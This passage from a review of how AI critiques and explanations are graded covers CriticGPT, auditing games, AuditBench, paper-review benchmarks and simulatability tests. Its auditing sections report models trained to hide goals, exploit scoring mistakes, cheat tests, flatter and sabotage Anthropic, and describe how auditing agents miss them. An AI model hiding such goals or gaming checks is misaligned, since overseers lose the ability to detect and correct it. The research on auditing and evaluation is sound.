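A larger $\lambda$ makes the procedure pick longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five criticized passages. Longer critiques missed fewer serious problems but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. The team doesn't know which setting would be best for training a model, because finding out would require a separate set of human ratings for each one.

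Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments balanced finding problems against avoiding trivial or false complaints better than CriticGPT did at any setting. They often deleted comments and only occasionally added new ones. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer trivial or false complaints. Contractors working alone made the fewest such complaints but missed more problems. A grade based only on planted bugs would give the contractors no credit for deleting bad comments.

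### Auditing games

Researchers can plant a flaw in an AI model as well as in a program. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the goal of exploiting mistakes in how its training scored its answers, and not to reveal that goal. Four teams of people who didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

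Four teams are too few to compare auditing methods, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. AI agents can start from scratch as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. The agent won the same game in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used this game while developing the agent.

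A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each test model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts that were only possibly worrying. A person had to read these, and the count of behaviours found doesn't include that work.

AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, covers a much wider range. Its 14 behaviours include constant flattery, invented citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught a model each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with made-up documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways, so every behaviour appears in four models.

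The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that there was a planted behaviour. After using up its text budget, it had to reduce its findings to at most ten predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked whether any of them described the real behaviour, and rejected vague answers. With the best tool, another model wrote up to 100 document openings, the audited model continued each one, and the agent received all the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0%, from 35.5% with ordinary chat alone.

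### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Other tools produced good evidence but didn't help the agent reach the right conclusion, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They could measure it because they knew which behaviour was planted. First they gave a tool's results directly to a model and asked whether the results contained strong evidence of that behaviour. Then they gave the tool to the agent and checked its final predictions.

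In two thirds of the runs that offered a basic version of the document tool, which handled one opening at a time, the agent never used it. The version that produced 100 results at once probably did better largely because the agent didn't have to think of good openings or keep trying.

Extra evidence could also distract the agents. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, holds many test conversations with a model, and agents could read summaries of the most worrying ones. Agents that read them asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Overall, the success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

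In other cases the agents had the right evidence but misread it. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool that reads a model's internal activity showed signs of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

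An audit report with the right evidence and the wrong diagnosis gets no credit under this method. That is reasonable for grading the agent, but less so for grading a report that a human expert will read, because the expert may recognize the flaw from the evidence.

### The effect of ten guesses

A limit of ten predictions is generous. Suppose an auditor makes $n$ independent guesses, each with a probability $p$ of being right. The chance that at least one is right is

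$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each guess has a 5% chance of identifying the planted flaw, ten independent guesses have about a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of identifying it at least once.

Real guesses are rarely independent. If ten guesses each have a 5% chance of being right, and they name ten different behaviours of which only one can be right, the list has a 50% chance of including the right one. If they are ten versions of the same idea, that chance may be only slightly above 5%. A list therefore scores better when it covers many different possibilities, even if the auditor has little reason to believe any of them.

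AuditBench instructs the agent to finish with close to the maximum number of predictions if it has enough evidence, and to keep the ones it is less sure of. One correct prediction earns full credit, even if the other nine are wrong.

It is hard to know how much of the 35.5% reflects real detection, even though the instructions ask agents to support each prediction with quotations and comparison tests. A useful baseline would be the success rate of an agent that writes ten predictions without talking to the model. That agent would probably list flattery and excessive deference to users, because they are well-known faults of chatbots, and both are among the 14 planted behaviours.

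The comparison between tools is more trustworthy, because the agent had ten predictions with each tool. But a company trying to find out what was wrong with its own model would have to investigate all ten, and at least nine might be false.

### Errors inserted into research papers

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in research papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. One language model proposed changes to the text, and a second removed any that looked like typos or weren't errors. Some changes were small, such as a flipped sign in an equation. Others introduced false claims, broken reasoning or flawed experiments.

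A reviewer got credit only if it quoted the altered passage and a model grader decided it had explained the right error. The results below cover 24 papers. OpenAIReview, an open-source system that isn't made by OpenAI, reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. Reviewer3 is a commercial product.

| Reviewer | All errors | Experiments | Claims | Reasoning | Small mathematical changes |
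|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with a single prompt | 59.8% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5% | 35.4% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 18.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with six different models, and the combined reviews caught 83.3% of the errors. But combining reviews, like making ten guesses, also accumulates false alarms, and nobody counted them.

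Even a perfect reviewer might not score 100% on this test. The researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. The combined score of 83.3% may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

Reviewer3 scores low partly because it reports a few high-priority problems, whereas OpenAIReview tries to list everything. The gap between them was much smaller in another test from the same study. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of unaltered papers, one of which had done better by measures such as citations, awards and review scores, and checked whether the systems made more comments on the weaker one. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 did so for 83% of pairs and Reviewer3 for 80%. Counting comments is a crude test, and citations and awards are imperfect signs of quality, but the result is a reason not to conclude from the planted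 errors alone that Reviewer3 is barely a third as good.

### Real problems that earn no credit

Grading against planted flaws has the same weakness as grading against an incomplete reference, because real problems that aren't on the list earn no credit. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a comment on an unaltered passage may be a false alarm or may identify an error that was already in the paper. They would need experts to determine which.

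The first version of AuditBench, for example, contained a serious flaw that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 records of investigations for unexpected behaviour and found that in about a fifth of them, the audited model finished its answer and then wrote a reply from an imaginary user. The cause was a mistake in the training data for one of the two methods of preventing confessions. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. An agent that had reported this real defect would have received no credit for it.

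Natural flaws are common even in work that has passed a check. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. Some of the difference may be because the critiques were persuasive, but the first raters had clearly missed real problems.

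### When planted flaws differ from natural ones

The bugs that contractors insert differ from the ones ChatGPT produces naturally. McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. They also trained other models to distinguish altered code from unaltered code, to test whether the editing had left obvious traces. Small models struggled, which suggests that critics couldn't find the bugs just by looking for signs of editing.

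However, training on planted bugs taught the version of CriticGPT without the search procedure to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. On natural bugs, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had had more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT was both more precise and more comprehensive on natural bugs. So the planted bugs were useful for training, but they left gaps that a test on more planted bugs wouldn't have revealed.

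Naturally occurring errors that were hard to find were a bigger problem. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one of which passed all the tests and one of which failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early AI critic made no significant difference to their accuracy, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either. Its successors are far more capable, so the result may not hold today, but it shows that success on one kind of bug may not carry over to another.

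The agent's success also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. Averaged across tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest of their four types of model, which had learned the behaviour from made-up documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations. With the best tool, which had models continue documents, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the easiest type. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool probably did so well on the easiest type partly because it matched how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Nobody knows which type is most like a model that develops an unwanted behaviour by accident.

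When a language model plants the flaws, it may choose ones that language models easily detect. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could make their scores too high. Local edits also can't test everything a reviewer should do. It is hard, for example, to make a paper unoriginal by changing a paragraph. When the researchers grouped comments from human and AI reviews by subject, people had written 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as complaints that it wasn't original.

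### Charging for wrong claims

A grader can discourage long lists by deducting marks for every wrong claim. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 1 and each wrong guess loses 0.1. Ten independent guesses with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of including the correct diagnosis, but on average 9.5 of them will be wrong, so the expected score is 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55. A single guess with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34. Without the deduction, both would score about 0.40 on average.

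Penalizing false alarms would also reflect what readers dislike. In Nguyen and colleagues' public trial of OpenAIReview, users disliked 283 comments, of which 38.5% were false alarms. False alarms, trivial complaints and unreasonable requests for detail together made up 71%. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the trial can't show how common false alarms were overall. It does suggest that false alarms annoy people most, and the test with planted errors didn't measure them.

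To penalize false claims fairly, someone has to distinguish them from real problems that nobody planted. CriticGPT's raters did this by judging separately whether a critique contained a fake problem, but they agreed less on this question than on some others.

Including some clean cases takes less work. If researchers have good reason to think that a model has no serious hidden behaviour, they can treat an accusation against it as a false alarm. One agent in Anthropic's study had to write tests that distinguished models with a particular behaviour from models without it, and its tests did so in 88% of runs. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used clean cases for a full audit. A person working with an AI agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't flag two harmless ones. Two clean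 models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both.

### More varied and more natural flaws

Researchers can also plant a wider range of flaws, so that no single type decides the result. In AuditBench, the agent recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it recognized a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. A benchmark built on either behaviour alone would have been misleading about Petri. Variety makes it easier to see when a result depends on one kind of flaw, but it can't guarantee that the planted flaws are realistic. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle errors like those that models make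 naturally, instead of paying people to invent them.

The other option is to add flaws that people have found in real use. Trębacz and colleagues tested their code reviewer on problems in OpenAI's own code that the programmers involved had confirmed. It consistently caught a larger share of the problems in human-written code than of those in AI-written code. A benchmark made only from human code would have overestimated how well the reviewer checks AI-written code, which is becoming its main use.

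A collection of natural flaws is more realistic, but it contains only problems that someone has already noticed. Trębacz and colleagues point out that if their reviewer finds something new when given more time to think, this test can't show whether the finding is correct. A person has to check it or try fixing the problem to see whether the code improves.

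## Can a critique be scored by the correction it produces?

One way to test a critique is to act on it. If a critic reports that a program crashes on empty lists, a programmer can rewrite that part and run the tests again. This method works even if nobody else had noticed the problem, so it doesn't need a reference critique or a planted flaw. It does need a way to tell whether the revised work is better.

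A *downstream score* grades a text by how well someone performs a later task with its help. The later task is usually revision for critiques, and for explanations it might be predicting what a system will do. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) justify this method in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* by arguing that a good critique should lead to a better revision.

### The gain over an unaided revision

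A reviser, who can be a person or a model, receives the original work with the critique and produces a new version. But a second attempt often fixes mistakes without any help, so the critique deserves credit only for the difference it makes:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct after revision with the critique}) - P(\text{correct after revision without it})$$

Both revisions should start from the same work and use the same reviser, with the same time or computing budget. Because a model's revisions vary between attempts, researchers need to average over several. If quality is a matter of degree, they can use average quality instead of the probability of being correct.

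The gain depends heavily on the reviser's skill. Suppose three revisers receive the same accurate critique of the same wrong answers:

| Reviser | Fixed without the critique | Fixed with the critique | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 8% | 0.03 |
| Middling | 40% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Strong | 95% | 97% | 0.02 |

A good critique can produce little gain if the reviser is too weak to carry out the repair or strong enough to hardly need the critique. A low gain therefore shows that a critique is bad only if the reviser had both the ability and the room to improve.

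*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) found a similar dependence when 17 language models critiqued and then corrected a fixed set of answers, 48.4% of which were right at the start. GPT-4 solved 74.3% of the problems by itself, and its corrections raised the share of right answers to 70.0%. LLaMA-2-70B solved 55.5%, and its corrections lowered the share to 46.9%. Each model wrote its own critiques, so some of the difference may come from the quality of the critiques rather than from skill at revising.

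The gain also depends on what the final check measures. In the running example of a system with flaws A to F, critique X names A, D and E, and critique Y names A and B. If the reviser would have noticed A anyway, neither critique gets credit for it. If B leaks private data while D and E are spelling mistakes, a test for leaks gives Y full credit and X none. A check that passes only a flawless system gives both zero, because F remains after either revision. All-or-nothing checks therefore suit a maths solution with one decisive error better than a long report with many separate problems.

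### Right verdicts with poor reasons

Verdict matching takes less effort, since it checks only whether the critic correctly called the work right or wrong. Lin and colleagues graded critiques this way, using the F1 score for spotting wrong answers, and measured the corrections separately. Their results show that a verdict reveals little about the rest of a critique. GPT-4 scored 81.6 out of 100 when it gave only a verdict, with no information about the errors, and 78.8 when the prompt also asked for an analysis.

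Tang and colleagues, who built the RealCritic benchmark, checked how often a correct verdict comes with a poor analysis. They used CriticBench's prompts to have a language model critique solutions to 100 maths problems, and asked graduate students in science and engineering to judge the results:

| Critique quality | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
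| Low | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |

Of all the critiques, 30.1% were poor, and 26.0% were poor but came with a correct verdict, so verdict matching would have passed about 86% of the poor critiques. In these cases, the critic had missed the real error in a wrong solution or claimed to find an error in a right one.

The 86% figure depends on an odd definition of quality. When the verdict was wrong, the students marked a critique as poor only if its analysis contradicted that verdict. A critique could therefore approve a wrong solution and still count as high quality, as long as its analysis agreed with its verdict. If all critiques with wrong verdicts count as poor, the share of poor critiques that verdict matching would pass falls to 58%. Under either definition, 32% of the critiques with a correct verdict had a poor analysis.

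### RealCritic

RealCritic scores a critique by the corrected answer that follows it instead of by its verdict. A model receives a question and a proposed solution, writes a critique, and then gives a corrected solution. Its score is the share of final answers that are right. The benchmark has eight tasks, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. They range from school arithmetic to olympiad problems and graduate-level science, and every question has a known answer.

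About half of the proposed solutions were right to begin with, so Tang and colleagues compared the scores with a baseline of 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini, the best of six models, all now outdated, scored 65.6%, and GPT-4o scored 55.1%. When the models critiqued and corrected their own solutions instead, five of the six ended up with fewer right answers than they had at first. Only o1-mini improved, by 3.3 percentage points.

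The 50% baseline is the score of a reviser that changes nothing. A reviser that works without a critique can score well above that on easy questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's final answers were right 82.1% of the time, 32 percentage points above the baseline, but it answered 92.4% of the same questions correctly when it started from scratch. Averaged over all eight tasks, four of the six models would have scored at least slightly higher by ignoring the proposed solution and solving the problem themselves.

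The method's main loophole is that a model can write a critique, ignore it and solve the problem afresh, and the critique will still be scored on that solution. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt to discourage this and designed a check in which a second model looks for solutions that come before the critique or sidestep the errors named in it. Experts reviewed 100 critiques by hand and found that 98% followed the required procedure, so the researchers left the check optional.

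That is good evidence that the models followed the format, but weak evidence that the critiques caused the corrections. The models might have reached the same answers without the critiques. To find out, researchers would have to remove the critique and see whether the score falls. It would also help to give the critique to a separate reviser, because RealCritic has the same model write the critique and the correction, so it can't distinguish a good critic from a good problem-solver.

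### Why an unaided revision is needed for comparison

A study of expert critiques shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked finance professionals to compare AI answers to business questions, choose the best, and write what they liked and what they would improve. A language model then revised the answers in two ways. One revision followed the written critiques. The other used only the experts' votes, so the model had to infer why the winning answer was better and what it still lacked.

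For 50 of the questions, 100 other professionals rated the winning answer and both revisions from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which. The winning answer averaged 6.87, the revision with critiques 7.33 and the revision without them 7.29. In a before-and-after comparison, the critiques would appear to improve the answer by 0.46 points. But the revision with critiques scored only 0.04 points higher than the one without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

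This doesn't show that expert criticism is useless. The second revision still relied on the experts' votes, and its instructions differed in other ways too. The critiques were also thin, with about a third of the suggestions for improvement either blank or no more than five words long. Results also varied between questions in ways the averages don't show. The version based on critiques had the highest rating on 22 of the 50 questions, the version based on votes on 10, and the original on 18.

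Ling and colleagues also found that revision could make answers worse. Answers originally rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, while some of the weakest gained as much as 4. Part of this pattern is probably chance, because a luckily high rating for the original makes the gain look smaller. But the researchers also saw revisions that restructured strong answers unnecessarily and made them less specific.

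In their study of critique training, Yu and colleagues measured critique utility, the probability that a judge prefers the revised answer to the original. To estimate it during training, they had a model revise each answer five times using the same critique. A second model compared each revision with the original twice, once in each order. The revision earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the critic's reward was the average over the ten comparisons.

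On this scale, shown here from 0 to 100, a reviser that changes nothing scores 50. In the final tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, models that revised their own answers without a critic scored 72.6. With critiques from an untrained LLaMA-2-7B, they scored 70.8, about 21 points better than making no changes but slightly worse than revising without a critic. After training, the same critic raised the score to 81.1, which is 8.5 points better than revising without a critic.

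Yu and colleagues also found that training the critic on the results of revision worked better than training it to write critiques that a model grader preferred, which gave a score of only 72.3. The critic trained on revisions helped most with conversation and question answering but didn't help with summaries, where it scored 77.4, compared with 77.6 for revision without a critic.

### Reference scores beside revision gains

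It is reassuring when two grading methods with different weaknesses favour the same critic. Li, Wang and colleagues (*EnGRICH*, 2026) used both references and revisions to evaluate models that compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better one. The researchers had trained their own model partly on human critiques.

One reference score is the F1 match between the claims in a model's critique and those in a human's. It covers only cases in which every model being compared chose the right answer, so a model can't raise its score by choosing correctly more often. The other is the share of a model's correct choices whose main arguments have little in common with the human's. Rewarding a 12-billion-parameter version of the model for covering the right points raised its F1 from 15.0 to 19.4 out of 100 and reduced the share of correct choices with poorly matching arguments from 25.8%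 to 17.1%. Even the higher F1 is low, as one would expect when many different criticisms are valid.

For the revision test, Li and colleagues gave the critiques to two other models, which they didn't train. These editors worked on maths problems, programming tasks and difficult open-ended requests. They were told not to solve the problem afresh or change anything the critique hadn't mentioned. This safeguard is stricter than RealCritic's, although a capable editor might still not follow the instructions.

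Critiques from the EnGRICH model did better than those from the rival training methods on both the reference scores and the revision test. The revision result is more independent, because the training had rewarded something close to a match with human critiques. But the size of the revision gain is hard to interpret. The editor's own model first wrote eight possible answers, and the critic picked two for the editor to work from. The researchers measured the gain against a single direct answer, so a critic that is good at picking answers could produce a large gain even if its critique were worthless. Giving the editor the same two answers without the critique would separate the effect of the critique from the effect of the selection.

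The later task can also be training a model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had model graders mark answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). They then trained small models to earn high marks and tested the quality of the trained models' answers. In one version the grader marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 10.

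The more accurate judgments often didn't produce the better model. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false marks in all four settings, yet training with ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. With a much weaker grader, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but produced the better model in only three of eight comparisons.

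Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings mainly to fewer ties. Their training method samples eight answers to each question and learns from the differences between the answers' marks. With true-or-false marks, roughly 26% to 38% of pairs of answers got identical totals, and the model can't learn from a tie which answer to imitate. Ratings could therefore be useful in training even when they were less accurate.

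The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. Many of the differences between trained models were tiny. The judgments treated as correct came from three stronger language models rather than from people, and the accuracy measure gave partial credit for near misses on ratings but not on true-or-false marks. Still, the explanation based on ties is convincing, so a trained model's success is weak evidence that the judgments behind it were correct.

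### Critiques for human readers

An overseer often wants to decide whether to trust some work, rather than repair it. The formula for the gain still applies if it counts correct decisions instead of correct revisions. Researchers would then compare how often people judge the work correctly with and without the critique.

Early research measured whether critiques helped people find flaws, which is easier than measuring the corrections that critiques produce. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI gave people AI-written critiques of the answers they were checking. People found more flaws with the critiques than without them, including serious ones, although the largest increase was in minor flaws. They took little extra time, edited only 15.3% of the AI criticisms they used, and gave the answers lower ratings.

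A critic can help a reviewer catch more flaws and still make the reviewer's decisions worse overall. Suppose someone reviews 100 programs, half of them faulty, and without help correctly rejects 30 faulty ones and approves 40 sound ones. A critic that complains about everything might raise the correct rejections to 45 but cut the correct approvals to 20, so the total number of correct decisions would fall from 70 to 65. A fair test must therefore include sound work as well as faulty work.

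Direct evidence about decisions is scarce. In the CriticGPT project, an early AI critic didn't help contractors tell correct programs from faulty ones, but that critic is long outdated. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (October 2026), a small study, gave four people the same AI critique of a conference paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the ratings in the original review were 3, 6, 6 and 8.

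The study raises the possibility that the critique anchored the readers by pulling their judgments towards its own. The senior reviewer recommended rejection both times. Four ratings of one paper can't establish anchoring, and nobody knows what the correct rating was. But if a shared critique does make people agree more, their agreement isn't evidence that they are right, because a misleading critique could have the same effect.

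### Criticism that a revision can't test

Many texts have no final answer to check. For feedback on fiction, *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) asked people whether following a suggestion would improve the story, with three people judging each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. Kim and colleagues similarly asked scientists whether addressing a criticism would meaningfully improve a paper. Graders can then assess feedback that nobody has acted on, but they have to predict the improvement instead of observing it. Yu and colleagues had a model compare the old and new versions. This tests an actual revision, but the score depends on the model's preferences.

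Some true criticisms also describe problems that the reviser can't fix, and these may be the most important ones for an overseer to know about. METR criticized an Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey that was too small. An editor with only the text of the report can't survey more people. They could delete the claim or word it more cautiously, but the evidence for the conclusion would be just as weak. A grader that checked only for a corrected survey would give this criticism no credit, and one that rewarded better prose might give it credit for the wrong reason.

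The opposite problem arises when the critique includes the solution. If a critic solves a maths problem and gives the answer, almost any reviser can copy it, and the gain will be large even if the critique never explains what went wrong. The score then mostly measures the critic's ability to solve problems. This may be fine for a developer who just wants working code, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know why a system failed. Researchers can test for this by giving another reviser only the answer. If that produces the same gain, the rest of the critique did not measurably improve the correction.

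Evaluators can limit what the critic passes on. When Zhang and colleagues used a grader to guide revisions, it first read the rubric and chose one to three types of improvement from a fixed list of eight. It then wrote its feedback in a separate step, without seeing the rubric. Revised answers scored 1.1 to 22.8 percentage points higher than the originals, but the study did not compare them with answers revised without feedback. Separating the steps makes it harder for the grader to leak the rubric's contents, but its feedback can still include an answer it worked out itself.

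A critic who correctly says that nothing needs to change always earns zero if the score is the improvement over the original. It is fairer to compare the result with a revision made without the critique, because revisers sometimes spoil good work. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the share of right answers fell on average from 48.4% to 46.5% when models could revise every answer, but rose to 55.1% when they could change only the wrong ones. A critique that persuades the reviser to leave a right answer alone can therefore improve on unaided revision.

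But the gain from approving a right answer depends on how often the reviser would otherwise spoil it. If an unaided reviser spoils 10% of right answers and correct approval reduces this to 2%, the approval is worth 0.08. If the reviser never spoils a right answer, a careful confirmation scores zero, the same as an empty critique. For work that is already right, verdict matching is the better measure despite its faults, because it credits the critic for recognizing that the work is sound.

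## Can an explanation be scored by what it lets a reader predict?

Someone who understands why a system behaves as it does should be able to predict its behaviour in other cases. Researchers can therefore score an explanation by giving it to a reader, asking for predictions, and comparing them with what the system does. They usually can't score an explanation by the corrections it leads to, because explanations rarely propose anything to fix.

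The aim is to find out whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning it correctly describes what caused the behaviour. An explanation is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, even if it is false. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation mentions only a low income. A loan officer might well find this explanation plausible, since low income is a common reason to refuse a loan.

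Comparing explanations with human-written references rewards plausibility. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that when a model answers a question wrongly, an explanation that supports the right answer will resemble the human reference more than one that supports the model's answer. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. Prediction is one proxy for it, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rely on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

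### Accuracy with and without the explanation

*Simulatability* is the improvement in a reader's predictions:

$$\text{simulatability} = P(\text{correct with the explanation}) - P(\text{correct without it})$$

Suppose a reader sees 100 loan applications and correctly predicts 60 of the model's decisions. With the model's explanations, the reader predicts 85 correctly, so simulatability is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. On an easier set of 100 applications, the reader might improve from 90 correct predictions to 95. The final accuracy is higher, but simulatability is only 0.05.

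This test has a loophole if the reader is predicting the decision being explained. "The model rejected this application because the income was too low" reveals the decision, whether or not income had anything to do with it. Hase and colleagues call this *leakage*. In one of their examples, a model was asked what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. It chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted.

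To detect leakage, Hase and colleagues give the reader the explanation without the question. If the reader can still predict the answer, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate simulatability separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the average of the two. The loan example might look like this:

| Explanations | Number | Correct without | Correct with | Simulatability |
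|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 50 | 78 | 0.35 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 7 | −0.15 |

The leakage-adjusted score is (0.35 − 0.15)/2 = 0.10, well below the original 0.25. In the table, explanations that don't reveal the decision make the reader's predictions worse.

Hase and colleagues used a small language model as the reader and found large differences between raw and adjusted scores. On a set of common-sense questions, the reader predicted 92.3% of the answers with explanations from one method and 90.1% with explanations written by people. But the adjusted score was 14.7 percentage points for the human explanations and −1.3 for the method's, which was indistinguishable from zero.

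Leaking isn't a fault in itself. By the same test, about 85% of the human explanations leaked on the common-sense questions, and about 97% on a second task. Giving leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight can therefore make the score depend heavily on a few unusual explanations. On the second task, the 3% of human explanations that didn't leak determined half of the score.

Crowd workers also rated the explanations for quality, and their ratings didn't follow the adjusted scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, although the effect was small.

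### Predictions about new cases

Asking about a different case avoids most leakage. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*, where a counterfactual is a changed version of the original input. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't, so the reasonable-sounding explanation misled the reader about GPT-4.

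Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions related to each explanation. People worked out which answer the explanation implied for each question, and skipped questions for which it implied none. *Simulation precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer. A narrow explanation can get a perfect score by implying very little, so Chen and colleagues also measured *generality*, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions people could answer.

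On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Both models are long outdated. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers made models justify the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (between 0.01 and 0.02), while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Each explanation's precision came from only a handful of questions, so the true correlation between precision and plausibility may be somewhat higher. But the result gives no reason to think that choosing the explanations people find plausible would also select the ones that predict behaviour.

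Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added this comparison and divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{P(\text{correct with}) - P(\text{correct without})}{1 - P(\text{correct without})}$$

The reader who went from 60 to 85 correct predictions has a normalized gain of 0.25/0.40, or about 63%.

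Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on cases from seven datasets, most of them real records about patients, employees or bank customers. The new case usually differed from the original in at most two details, such as a patient's age. Five other language models acted as readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers predict its answers, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with both people and language models as readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

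The averages don't show that in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

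### When two explanations predict equally well

Good predictions don't prove that an explanation gives the real cause. Suppose the bank's model rejects everyone under 25, and in the test every applicant under 25 rents while everyone older owns a home. "It rejects people under 25" and "it rejects renters" then lead to the same predictions. The test can distinguish them only if it includes someone like a 40-year-old who rents or a 20-year-old who owns a home. Real data may contain few such people, and invented cases may be unrealistic.

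Mayne and colleagues found that another model's explanations can help a reader predict a model's behavior almost as well as the model's own explanations do. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 models. The other three families showed similar drops. Mayne and colleagues take the consistent advantage of self-explanations as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

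That is a reasonable interpretation of the difference, but the similarity matters more for grading. Explanations by models with no access to the original model's internal workings kept about 90% of the predictive value. The two models may have reasoned alike, so that one's explanation was true of the other, or any sensible account of the case may help a reader predict what the model will do. The score can't show which is true, so it is better evidence that an explanation is useful than that it is faithful.

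### Descriptions of a network's parts

Researchers also explain what parts of a network respond to. An *activation* is the number that a part of the network produces as it processes a word. If a neuron's activations are high on the names of rivers and low elsewhere, "river names" is a good description of it.

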